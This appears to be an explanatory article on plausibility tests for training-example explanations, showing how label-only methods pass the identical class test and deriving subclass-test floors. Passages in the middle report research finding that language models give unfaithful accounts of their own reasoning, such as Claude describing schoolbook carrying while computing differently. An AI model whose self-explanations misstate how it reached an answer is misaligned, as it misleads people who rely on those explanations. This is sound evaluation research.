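# Plausibility tests for explanations: how to keep them from rewarding methods that only match class labels

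## What is a plausibility test, and how can matching labels pass it?

A plausibility test measures whether an explanation of a machine-learning model's output would convince the person reading it. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such models understandable to people, use these tests to compare explanation methods and decide which to recommend. Some tests run automatically, without human raters, which makes them cheap. But a method can pass some of these tests using only the model's final answer.

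### Classifiers, labels and explanations

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. Given a photograph, it assigns a probability to each class ("cat", "dog", "frog"), and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label. The model learns to do this from training examples, each of which pairs an input with a true label, usually supplied by a person. The predicted label can differ from the true label. If the classifier outputs "cat" for a photograph of a fox, an explanation has to account for "cat", because that is what the model predicted.

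A similarity-based explanation shows the user the training example that scores highest against the input on a function called a relevance metric. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) tested fourteen such metrics in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*. They compared these explanations to the way people decide by precedent, such as concluding that a picture is a cat because similar pictures in the past were cats.

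Other methods highlight parts of the input. For the review "I like this movie", a highlight on "like" would explain the prediction "positive". *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, feature attribution, as a list of scores, one for each dimension of the input.

Written reasons are free text. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, reprint an example in which a model must decide whether a sentence about a man touching a truck follows from one about a man leaning over a pickup truck. The written reason is that leaning over the truck implies touching it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats chain-of-thought, the step-by-step text that a language model produces before its answer, as a separate form of explanation.

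### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, and much later work relies on this distinction. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. Some authors use "persuasiveness" for plausibility and "fidelity" for faithfulness.

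In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers traced how the company's model Claude adds 36 and 59. They found parallel paths, one that approximated the size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit. When they asked Claude how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. This explanation is highly plausible because it is correct arithmetic, gives the right answer, and matches how most readers would do the sum. But it is wrong about what happened inside the model, at least as far as the tracing method could show, and Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the total computation.

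Newer models still have this problem. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which frontier models produced unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts. For instance, a model may answer "Yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X. At least one of those answers is false, even if the text before it seems sensible.

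A thought experiment from Schuff and colleagues shows why no single score can capture both plausibility and faithfulness. In it, a system with a faithful and convincing explanation is replaced by one that reaches its answers differently, while the explanation stays the same. The explanation is no longer faithful, but it is still as plausible as before because the user sees the same words.

The gap matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here.

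Testing whether users do better with an explanation also fails to show that the explanation reflects how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights correctly show which words the model relied on.

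*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) comes close to saying that nobody should aim for plausibility. It describes plausibility as an incentive of the explainer that serves purposes including persuasion, and it treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI as an ethical issue. But an accurate explanation that users find absurd or unreadable will not help them, so some check on how people react to explanations seems worth keeping, provided nobody mistakes it for a check on faithfulness.

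Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, report that most studies measure plausibility either by asking people to rate the explanations or by comparing them with explanations that people wrote. The results of both methods depend on who those people are. A patient may accept a medical explanation full of technical terms, while a doctor would spot its flawed reasoning. Ratings also take time and money, which is part of the appeal of automatic checks.

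### What a minimal requirement can show

Hanawa and colleagues noted that the field had no standard test for either property and that designing one remained an open problem. They settled for minimal requirements, which are conditions any acceptable method should meet. One such requirement is that the training example a method displays should belong to the class the model predicted. A method fails this requirement if, for example, it explains the prediction "cat" by showing a dog. They argue that users who see such an explanation will think the model is making errors, even when its predictions are accurate, and will start to ignore it. They base this argument on research into algorithm aversion, people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

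This is a fairly convincing reason to reject methods but a much weaker reason to adopt one. An eye test can rule out a bad pilot candidate, but passing it isn't evidence that the candidate can land a plane. Jacovi and Goldberg point to a similar asymmetry for faithfulness, where one counterexample can be enough to reject a method, while a proof would require checking a very large number of inputs, perhaps all of them. A minimal requirement has a further limitation, since meeting it on every possible input would still establish only that basic condition.

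Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover "limited aspects" of plausibility and faithfulness. For the two plausibility tests, they report a success rate, the share of test inputs on which a metric passed, and they recommend the metric with the best record. That is reasonable if the alternatives fail. But reporting a success rate can lead readers to think that a metric with a higher rate gives better explanations, which doesn't follow when the tests check only a minimal requirement.

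### A method that shows a random cat

Suppose a training set has ten classes of 1,000 images each, and a classifier labels a photograph of a tabby on a sofa "cat". An explanation method uses only that label, ignoring the photograph and everything inside the model. It randomly picks one of the 1,000 training images labeled "cat" and shows the user a Siamese kitten in a garden.

The test requires the example to share the predicted class. The method draws only images from that class, so the kitten passes, as would any other image it could have drawn for any photograph. A method that drew at random from the whole training set would pass about 10% of the time. The improvement to 100% comes entirely from using the predicted label.

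The user already knew the predicted label. This particular kitten had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being shown for any photograph that the model classifies as a cat, and would have had the same chance with a completely different model that gave the same answer. The user therefore learns nothing from the picture about why this model classified this photograph as it did. The user might learn something about the training set, such as that its cats include kittens, but could have learned as much by browsing the "cat" folder.

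A procedure of this kind is a label-only method, and its expected score on a given test is that test's label-only floor. On the same-class requirement the floor is 100%, so no method can score higher than one that shows a random cat. Methods that show dogs still fail the requirement, but it cannot distinguish a careful method that passes from a label-only one.

The method also passes when the model is wrong. If the classifier mistakes a fox for a cat, the user sees a cat and gets no sign of the error. Requiring a match with the true label instead would be a poor fix. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that a method should be able to explain incorrect predictions just as it explains correct ones, and that scoring against true labels shifts the evaluation towards what people think the model should have done.

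A human rater might well do better than the automatic check here, since a Siamese in a garden is an odd example to use in explaining a prediction about a tabby on a sofa. Hanawa and colleagues have a stricter automatic test, which requires a match on a finer category that the model never saw as a label. Other forms of explanation can also convey only the label, as the random cat does. A highlighter can signal the label through the words it marks, and a written reason can restate the answer at greater length.

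### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law suggests why people might build something like the random cat, even without meaning to. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that a pattern found in past statistics tends to break down once policymakers try to use it "for control purposes". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities.

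Schuff and colleagues apply the law to explanation scores, whose validity can "wear off" even though their formulas stay the same. Suppose researchers test a score on a first batch of systems and find that it tracks what users value. Developers then build new systems mainly to raise that score. The first batch no longer represents the systems in use, so the original test is no longer evidence that the score tracks what users value.

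Schuff and colleagues looked for this effect on the leaderboard of HotpotQA, a benchmark in which a system answers a question and picks out the sentences that support its answer. The leaderboard ranks systems by how well their answers and supporting sentences jointly overlap with human annotations. The researchers had 75 crowdworkers rate ten real submissions and five artificial ones, with five workers per system and 25 questions per worker. They then correlated the leaderboard scores with the human ratings within a 12-month window that they moved along the submission dates. The correlations were moderately positive at first and then declined, some to below zero.

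This evidence is only suggestive, because the ten real systems are spread across several windows, with few points in each, and a narrower range of quality among later systems could also have lowered the correlations. But the argument needs little data, and it fits the same-class requirement closely. A metric that compares images without using labels has to detect something cat-like in a photograph of a cat to select another cat, so passing the test is weak evidence that the selected example is relevant. A newer method that receives the predicted label as an input can select a cat from the label alone, so its passing is no evidence of relevance.

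### How a method comes by a high score

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms behind the law. These categories are useful here because a method can score high without any cheating.

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) deliberately gamed comprehensiveness to show how easy it was. Comprehensiveness is a faithfulness score for highlights that measures how far the model's confidence drops after the evaluator deletes the highlighted words. The researchers trained a detector to tell intact texts from texts with words missing, and used it in a wrapper around an existing model. The wrapper passed intact texts to the original model. When the detector recognised a text without its highlighted words, the wrapper set the confidence in the predicted label to zero.

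On movie reviews, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of one highlighting method from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the predictions or highlights on intact reviews. Even random highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, above the 0.38 that the best ordinary method scored without the wrapper. Gaming the same-class requirement would be far easier, since one line of code can filter the training set by label.

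A researcher can select by score without any bad intent, simply by trying a dozen honest methods and keeping the one that scores highest. Manheim and Garrabrant call the resulting problem regressional. An imperfect measure equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest score favours methods whose scores are inflated by error as well as methods that are good. They consider this unavoidable.

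The damage done by selection varies. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) tests an extreme case, an explainer that searches directly for the highlights that score best on a target measure, and then checks it on four measures it had not optimised. Against six rivals, one of them random, the explainer came first on one measure, third on two and fifth on the last. Its performance did not collapse, but all four measures share the target's underlying idea that changing important features should change the prediction. On one of the four, random highlights beat every real method, which the paper traces to a fundamental flaw in the measure. The flaw would have been much harder to see without a random entry in the comparison.

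A method can also pass because it uses labels for reasons unrelated to any test. Grad-Cos, the relevance metric that Hanawa and colleagues recommend, compares two examples by how each would change the model's internal settings during training. Calculating that change requires a label: the true one for a training example and the predicted one for the new input. Examples with the same label tend to produce similar changes, so matching labels raise the Grad-Cos score even without any similarity between the images. Hanawa and colleagues themselves identify this as an essential part of the metric's success on the same-class requirement. Grad-Cos also compares the inputs, so it does more than pick a random example with the same label. But its pass rate on that requirement reflects both the labels and the inputs, and only the comparison of inputs has to do with finding a relevant example.

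These routes can reinforce one another. If a formula contains the label, selecting by score will tend to favour it, without any misconduct for the researcher to notice. Reading the formula may reveal that the label plays a role, but not how large that role is. To measure that, the researcher has to run a label-only method on the same test and compare the scores.

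## How do the identical class and identical subclass tests work?

The identical class test checks whether the training example that a method displays has the label that the model predicted for the input. The identical subclass test checks whether the example and the input share a finer category. The researchers removed this category from the labels before training the model, so a method cannot get it from the prediction. Hanawa and colleagues presented both tests at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2021.

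### The relevance metric and the top-ranked example

Call the model f and the new input x. The predicted label is ŷ = f(x), and the method has to explain the pair z = (x, ŷ). The training set D contains N examples, each a pair zᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ) of an input and its label. The relevance metric R scores each example in D against z, and the method shows the user the top scorer. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Criteria for Instance-based Explanation*, an earlier version of the paper, write the choice as

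z* = argmax R(z, zᵢ) over all zᵢ in D,

where argmax means the example that gives the highest score, not the score itself.

A simple R is the negative squared distance between the pixel values of two images, so the closest image ranks highest. This metric uses neither the labels nor the model. Another option compares the activations in the network's last hidden layer, the numbers it computes one step before its output. That metric depends on the model but takes no label as an input. Grad-Cos uses both the model and the labels.

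The definition also allows the label-only method. If R is 1 when the training label equals the predicted label and 0 otherwise, and ties are broken at random, the method returns the random cat. R receives the input x, but the definition doesn't require the score to depend on it.

### The class test

The method passes the identical class test on this input if the top-ranked example, z* = (x*, y*), has the label the model predicted (y* = ŷ).

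Hanawa and colleagues justify the condition with handwritten digits. They argue that a model can classify an image as "5" because it saw images of "5" during training, so one of those images should be the most relevant. Images of "3" and "6" also help determine the model's boundary around "5", so a same-class example is a sensible default but not the only defensible choice.

The true label plays no part in the condition, so inputs that the model gets wrong count towards the score like any others.

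Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024) include the class test in *quanda*, a software toolkit for evaluating training data attribution, the broader family of methods that score training examples for their relevance to a prediction. Their example code computes the predicted labels, then passes them to the attribution method as the outputs to explain and to the scoring function as the labels to match. This implementation is correct, since a method can't explain a prediction without the predicted label as input, but it means that every method's input includes the label used to score it.

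### From single inputs to a success rate

A metric either passes or fails on each test input. To score a metric, Hanawa and colleagues train a model, draw 500 test inputs at random, compute the relevance of every training example to each input, and record the share of inputs on which the metric passes. They repeat the whole procedure ten times and report the average success rate.

The tests use small training samples to keep the computation manageable. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as "bird" and "airplane", the sample is 5,000 images, so one metric requires 2.5 million relevance scores per run. The models were first pre-trained on all the CIFAR-10 training images, because their accuracy dropped a lot without it. In a subclass test, pre-training must also use only the coarser labels, so that the finer categories stay hidden from the model.

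The earlier version of the paper counted a metric as passing the class test if its success rate reached 0.5 on every dataset. Hanawa and colleagues call this "a quite loose condition" and say that practical use would need much higher rates.

### Merging classes to hide the subclasses

The subclass test requires a category that exists in the data but not in the labels. Hanawa and colleagues illustrate this with a model that classifies handwritten digits as "odd" or "even". Suppose it correctly classifies a "7" as odd. Any odd digit would satisfy the class test, but a user would expect to see another "7", since the model presumably learned from images of "7" that this shape is odd.

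In the experiments, the test works as follows:

1. Take a dataset with C original classes and randomly assign each one to a merged class, "A" or "B".
2. Replace every training label with "A" or "B", and train a model on those two labels.
3. Draw 500 test inputs that the model classifies correctly as "A" or "B".
4. For each input, find the top-ranked training example, with R receiving only the merged labels.
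5. Look up the original classes, now called subclasses, and count a pass if the example and the input have the same one.

An explanation passes the identical subclass test if s(z*) = s(z), where s(z) is the subclass of z. If cats and trucks are both in class "A", a truck given as the explanation for a cat passes the identical class test but fails the identical subclass test.

Merging classes changes the model itself, as one of the smaller experiments shows. The Vehicle dataset describes each vehicle by 18 numbers and has four classes. A logistic regression computes one weighted sum per class, each with 18 weights and a constant, so it needs 76 parameters. After the four classes are merged into two, it needs 38. The merged model has no output for "bus" or "van", so a metric can recover those categories only from the inputs or from distinctions the model made for its own task.

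The subclass test is strictly harder than the class test because, if the labels are consistent, passing the subclass test on an input means passing the class test on it too. For example, if both images are cats, they have the same merged label, and the model predicted that label correctly.

### Why the grouping is random

Hanawa and colleagues motivate the test with natural hierarchies, such as the labels of the image collection ImageNet, which come from a structured dictionary called WordNet, but they group the classes at random. Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) reuse the test in *DualView* and explain that random grouping leaves no semantic similarity or correlation between the subclasses of a merged class.

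If CIFAR-10 were grouped naturally into animals and vehicles, the model could do well by detecting fur and wheels, with little need to tell a cat from a dog. A metric that explained a cat with a dog might then describe the model accurately and still fail the test. If "A" instead contains cats, trucks, frogs, ships and horses, no obvious visual cue covers the whole group, so the model probably has to learn something about each kind. Hanawa and colleagues say that the test depends on the model having learned to distinguish the subclasses, and whether it has done so is a separate question for each model.

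Random grouping also prevents researchers from picking a grouping that favours their preferred metric. However, a random grouping can still be close to the natural one. Ten classes can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and six of those splits put all four CIFAR-10 vehicle classes together. That is about one draw in twenty, which is a reason to repeat the test with new random groupings.

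### Why only correct predictions count

The class test includes the model's mistakes, but the subclass test leaves them out because, according to Hanawa and colleagues, the subclass cannot match when the prediction is wrong. Suppose all cats belong to "A" and the model puts a photograph of a cat in "B". A sensible explanation of "B" would show an example from "B", perhaps a dog that resembles this cat. Requiring a cat would force the method to explain "B" with an example labelled "A", which would fail the class test.

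A prediction counts as correct here if it matches the merged label. A model that can't tell cats from trucks is still correct whenever it puts either one in "A", and those inputs stay in the test.

### Top-k versions

Users may find several examples more convincing than one, so Hanawa and colleagues also define stricter versions of both tests, which check the k training examples that a method ranks as most relevant. A method passes the top-k identical class test if all k examples have the predicted label, and the top-k identical subclass test if all k have the input's subclass. The experiments use k = 10.

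Requiring all ten examples to match makes the test much harder for a metric that is usually right. If each example matched 90% of the time, independently of the others, the metric would pass only 35% of the time. The label-only method still passes the class version, because it draws ten random cats instead of one.

### Deriving the label-only floor

On the class test, the label-only floor stays at 1 for any k, as long as each class has at least k training examples.

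The subclass test has a lower floor. The derivation below does not come from the papers on these tests. It assumes that all subclasses are the same size in the training set and equally common among the inputs tested. Because only correct predictions count, the second assumption requires a balanced test set and similar accuracy across subclasses.

An even cruder method than the random cat shows one particular cat whenever the model outputs "A" and one particular ship whenever it outputs "B". It passes on all the cats and ships and fails on everything else, so it scores 0.2, or two subclasses out of ten. The score is the same whichever subclass supplies each picture and however the ten subclasses are split between the two groups. Choosing the pictures at random for every input gives the same score on average.

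In general, suppose C subclasses are grouped into K merged classes. If an input's merged class contains m subclasses, a random example with the right merged label has the right subclass with probability 1/m. Summing this probability over the m subclasses in a merged class gives 1, so summing over all K merged classes gives K. Dividing by the C subclasses gives an average probability of K/C.

For CIFAR-10, C = 10 and K = 2. With five subclasses in each group, every input has a one-in-five chance of a match, so the floor is 0.2. With a split of three and seven, the floor is (3 × 1/3 + 7 × 1/7) / 10, which is also 0.2. This is useful because random assignment may not produce equal groups. Tossing a coin for each of the ten classes gives a five-five split only about a quarter of the time.

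Yolcu and colleagues use a different baseline for both tests, a method that assigns random scores to the whole training set. Its expected score is 1/C, or 0.1 on CIFAR-10. The two baselines differ because matching the merged label reduces the number of candidates. Suppose 500 of 5,000 training images are cats. With a five-five split, 2,500 images share the cats' merged label, including all 500 cats, so the chance of drawing a cat rises from 0.1 to 0.2. A metric that scores 0.2 therefore does twice as well as random scores but no better than the label alone.

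The table shows the results of both formulas for the six datasets in the experiments, each with its classes merged into two. TREC contains questions, AGNews contains news articles, and Segment contains image regions, each described by 19 numbers.

| Dataset | Original classes | Entirely random choice | Label-only floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
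| Segment | 7 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| TREC | 6 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| AGNews | 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Vehicle | 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The floor varies enough between datasets to make a fixed cut-off misleading. Hanawa and colleagues highlight success rates above 0.5 in their tables of subclass results. Such a rate is well above the floor on CIFAR-10, but a label-only method should average 0.5 on AGNews and Vehicle.

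One published result partly checks this arithmetic. Grad-Cos depends in part on the residual, which is the list of probabilities the model assigns minus a list with a 1 for the example's label and 0 elsewhere. With two classes, if the model gives "A" a 90% probability for an example labelled "A", the residual is (−0.1, 0.1). Any other example labelled "A" has a residual pointing in the same direction, and any example labelled "B" has one pointing in the opposite direction. The cosine between two residuals, which measures whether they point the same way, is therefore 1 for matching labels and −1 otherwise, so used alone it is a label-only method. Hanawa and colleagues report that it scored "around the chance level" on the subclass test. They give no number, but by the formula that level should be 0.2 on CIFAR-10, not 0.1.

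### When the assumptions fail

Differences in accuracy between the two groups have little effect on the floor. With a five-five split they have no effect, because every input has the same chance of a match. With a three-seven split, the floor rises from 0.200 to 0.207 if the model is right on 95% of inputs from the smaller group and 80% of those from the larger.

Unequal class sizes matter more. If a merged class has two subclasses and one is nine times the size of the other, a random draw matches with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, compared with 0.5 for equal sizes. For unbalanced data, running the label-only method is safer than relying on K/C.

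Scores also vary around the floor because of sampling noise. In a single run of 500 inputs, a method with a true rate of 0.2 typically scores within about 0.02 of that rate. Averaging ten independent runs reduces this margin to about 0.006, so a metric that averages 0.25 probably captures more than the label, while one that scores 0.21 in a single run may not.

A test that label-only methods rarely pass can still reward other methods that ignore the model. The earlier version of the paper included an identical instance test, in which the input is a training example and the metric has to rank that example first. With 500 training images per class, a label-only method would pass about once in 500 tries. But a method that compares pixels would pass every time without using the model, because no other image is closer to the input than its exact copy.

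### The floor for ten examples

On the top-10 subclass test with a five-five split, the probability that ten random draws all have the right subclass is (1/5)¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Drawing without repeats from 2,500 images barely changes this.

Unlike K/C, this figure depends on the grouping. A three-seven split gives about one in 200,000. If one subclass has a merged class to itself, every draw for that subclass matches, and the floor rises to 0.1. Researchers who report top-10 scores should therefore report the group sizes too.

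The one-in-ten-million figure also assumes that the ten draws are independent. A method could instead pick one random image with the predicted label and add that image's nine nearest neighbours in the training set. It would still use nothing about the input except its predicted label. But if neighbours tend to share a subclass, its ten examples will often be all cats or all trucks, and the method passes when the input belongs to the same subclass. With perfect clustering it would score 0.2, the same as with a single example. Any top-10 result between one in ten million and 0.2 could therefore come from the structure of the training set alone.

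## Which published scores come from matching labels?

On the class test, any published score could come from matching labels, because a label-only method scores 1. The subclass test is more informative, since a label-only method scores only 0.2 on CIFAR-10. Several of the metrics that Hanawa and colleagues tested in 2021 had perfect class scores on some models but scored barely higher than a label-only method on the subclass test. Grad-Cos, the metric they recommend, scores well above a label-only method on the subclass test, but its class score of almost 1 follows largely from its formula.

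A score at the floor is no evidence that a metric detects anything beyond the label. It also doesn't prove that the metric uses only the label, since the metric may use the input in ways that don't help find the subclass.

### The 2021 experiment

The researchers trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each of the six datasets (two of images, two of texts and two of numerical tables). They also trained MobileNetV2, a larger image network, on CIFAR-10, for a total of 13 models. MobileNetV2 has 2.2 million parameters, while the others have at most about 31,000 each. The training samples ranged in size from 423 vehicles to 6,000 news articles.

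Nine of the fourteen metrics compare two lists of numbers in one of three ways:

- **Distance** ranks the closest list highest.
- **Cosine** measures whether the lists point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. The length, or norm, of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
- **Dot product** multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. It equals the cosine times both lengths, so long lists get high scores.

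The numbers can be the raw inputs, the activations in the last hidden layer, or the activations in all hidden layers joined into one vector. Hanawa and colleagues included the raw-input versions, which don't use the model, as naive baselines. Logistic regression has no hidden layers, so the hidden-layer metrics have results for only seven models.

The other five metrics use gradients. A model's loss on an example measures how badly the model predicts the example's label, and the gradient lists how the loss would change with each parameter.

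- **Grad-Dot** is the dot product of two examples' gradients. It estimates how much a small training step on one example would reduce the loss on the other.
- **Grad-Cos** is the cosine of the same two gradients.
- **The influence function** estimates how much the loss on the input would rise if the training set had lacked the example. In practice it is a dot product of gradients, adjusted by a matrix called the Hessian that describes the curvature of the training loss.
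- **Relative influence** is the cosine version of the influence function.
- **The Fisher kernel** has the same form as the influence function but uses a different matrix, the Fisher information.

The three metrics that need a matrix have no results for MobileNetV2, where inverting the matrix would have taken too long.

### The averages

Grad-Cos averaged 0.996 on the class test and 0.753 on the subclass test. The influence function, probably the best known of the gradient metrics, averaged 0.372 and 0.309, respectively. The table also includes the other metrics that use the model. Most of its entries are averages of rounded scores, so the last digit may be off by one. The floor is the average of K/C over the same models, calculated as if all subclasses were the same size.

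| Metric | Models | Class | Subclass | Label-only floor (subclass) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Cos | 13 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Grad-Dot | 13 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Relative influence | 12 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Influence function | 12 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Fisher kernel | 12 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | 7 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.32 |
| Distance, all hidden layers | 7 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
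| Dot product, all hidden layers | 7 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Cosine, last layer | 7 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Distance, last layer | 7 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Dot product, last layer | 7 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

The influence function, the Fisher kernel and the last-layer dot product all have average scores below the floor. Replacing any of them with a random example of the predicted class should raise the scores on both tests.

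Grad-Cos beats the floor on all 13 models, by 0.15 on AGNews to 0.78 on MNIST, so it picks up more than the label. Its lead over the hidden-layer metrics is less certain, because its average includes six logistic regressions on which those metrics can't run. On the seven neural networks alone, Grad-Cos averages 0.72 on the subclass test, while the all-layer cosine averages 0.74 and scores higher on four of the seven.

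Hanawa and colleagues had a separate reason to reject the all-layer cosine. Their third test, the model randomization test, checks whether a metric ranks the training examples differently when a randomly initialized model replaces the trained one. The all-layer cosine's rankings from the two models had a correlation of 0.78 on MNIST and 0.77 on Segment, so much of each ranking did not depend on training. That is a good reason not to recommend the metric for every dataset. But on MobileNetV2, where it beats Grad-Cos by the widest margin, the correlation was only 0.02.

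### CIFAR-10 scores against the floor

MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 shows most clearly how little a class score can say about the subclass score. The table also gives the top-10 scores.

| Metric | Class | Subclass | Top-10 class | Top-10 subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product, last layer | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Distance, last layer | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Cosine, last layer | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
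| Grad-Cos | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Dot product, all hidden layers | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Distance, all hidden layers | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| *Label-only method (expected)* | *1.00* | *0.20* | *1.00* | *about 0* |

Excluding Grad-Dot, which does badly on everything, the three metrics with perfect class scores have the three worst subclass scores. A researcher who chose by the class test would pick a last-layer metric, but the all-layer cosine has the best subclass score, more than double the best last-layer score.

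The last-layer metrics don't take a label as input, so the label information they use must come from the activations. It is easy to recover there because the last hidden layer feeds directly into the output. Training pushes this layer to separate "A" from "B", but with merged labels it doesn't reward keeping cats apart from trucks within "A". Earlier layers still have to detect the shapes and textures that the decision depends on. This may be why including them helps so much, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

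The last-layer dot product comes closest to a label-only method. It favours training images with large activations, so one strongly activated image might be selected for every input in its group. That would give an expected subclass score of 0.2, and this metric scored 0.22.

The gap was even wider for logistic regression on CIFAR-10, where Grad-Dot scored 1.00 on the class test and 0.21 on the subclass test. On the top-10 versions it scored 1.00 and 0.00, so its ten examples almost always all had the predicted label but almost never all had the right subclass.

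The top-10 subclass scores of 0.06 for Grad-Cos and 0.16 for the all-layer cosine are hard to interpret because the training set's structure alone could produce scores of up to 0.2.

### Two tests, two models

Grad-Cos's scores on MobileNetV2, 0.99 on the class test and 0.54 on the subclass test, describe explanations of two different models, so the harder question may not account for the whole difference of 0.45. The network in the class test was trained on ten labels and was right 89% of the time, while the one in the subclass test was trained separately on two merged labels and was right 92% of the time. The logistic regression on CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 35% with ten labels and 71% with two. The inputs also differ, because only the class test includes those the model misclassified.

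Some scores are higher on the subclass test than on the class test. With logistic regression on MNIST, the influence function passed the class test 26% of the time and the subclass test 39% of the time. This couldn't happen if both tests used the merged model and the same inputs.

So the gap between the two scores doesn't measure how much of a class score came from the label. It is fairer to compare a subclass score with its label-only floor. Grad-Cos scores above that floor by 0.34, 0.23 and 0.19 on the three CIFAR-10 models.

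### Why Grad-Cos matches labels

Grad-Cos had a class score of 1.00 for the CIFAR-10 logistic regression, a model that gets about two in three photographs wrong. This is possible because the test ignores the true label. If the model calls a frog a truck, an explanation that shows a truck passes. Grad-Cos almost always shows the truck because of the algebra of logistic regression.

Write x for the input as a list of numbers. The model has a list of weights w_c for each class c, and it computes the dot product of w_c and x. A function called softmax turns the results into probabilities p_c. The loss for an example with label y is −log p_y, and its gradient with respect to the weights of class c is

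(p_c − 1) x if c = y, and p_c x otherwise.

The number in front of x is r_c, the entry for class c in the example's residual. The full gradient is therefore a stack of copies of the input, one per class, each multiplied by that class's residual. For two examples with inputs x and x′ and residuals r and r′, the dot product of the gradients is

Σ_c r_c r′_c ⟨x, x′⟩ = ⟨r, r′⟩ ⟨x, x′⟩,

where the angle brackets denote a dot product. This product is Grad-Dot. The length of each gradient is the length of its residual times the length of its input, so dividing by both gradient lengths gives

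Grad-Cos = cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′).

The second factor compares the images without using their labels. The first compares the residuals, and the signs of a residual's entries reveal the label. The entry for the example's own label is p_y − 1, which is zero or negative, while every other entry is a probability, which is zero or positive.

If two examples have the same label, their negative entries are in the same place. Every term in the sum Σ r_c r′_c is then zero or positive, so the cosine can't be negative. If the labels differ, each negative entry lines up with a positive one, which lowers the sum.

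Take a model with three classes that gives a new photograph probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for frog. It predicts "cat", so the residual is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). Compare two training images:

- An image labelled "cat", with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), has the residual (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1). Its cosine with the new photograph's residual is 0.98.
- An image labelled "dog", with probabilities (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), has the residual (0.1, −0.2, 0.1). The cosine is −0.65.

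As long as the images have a positive cosine, which they always do if pixel values are never negative, any cat gets a positive score and the dog gets a negative one, however much the dog looks like the new photograph.

The rule has exceptions, because two examples with different labels can have a positive residual cosine if the model gives both a high probability of some third class. For example, if the model's probabilities are (0.4, 0.25, 0.35) for a new photograph and (0.05, 0.3, 0.65) for a training image labelled "dog", the probability of "frog" in both makes the cosine slightly positive, at 0.03. But cat images with residual cosines near 1 would usually still score much higher than this dog image.

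For the 35% model, the cosine of the raw images, which is almost exactly the second factor, had a class score of 0.26 on its own. Multiplying it by the residual cosine raised the score to 1.00, which suggests how much the residual contributes.

The factorization is exact for the whole gradient only in models like logistic regression. In a neural network, it holds only for the gradient of the output layer, with the last hidden layer's activations in place of x. To test whether residuals still mattered in neural networks, Hanawa and colleagues took the smaller CIFAR-10 network and paired each test photograph with two random training images, one from the same class and one from a different class. They compared the distributions of Grad-Cos and the residual cosine over the two kinds of pair, and concluded that the residual cosine is essential for deep networks too.

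The residual cosine alone scored near chance on the subclass test, so they conjecture that it mainly helps Grad-Cos on the class test, and that Grad-Cos needs the rest of the gradient to find the subclass. This seems right, and it means that the evidence that Grad-Cos finds relevant examples comes from the subclass scores, and a class score of 0.996 adds very little.

Gradients in language models can carry similar superficial information. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) found adjusted gradient cosines near 0.4 between question sets that shared an answer format, and near 0.0 between sets that shared only a task.

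### A few examples that win for every input

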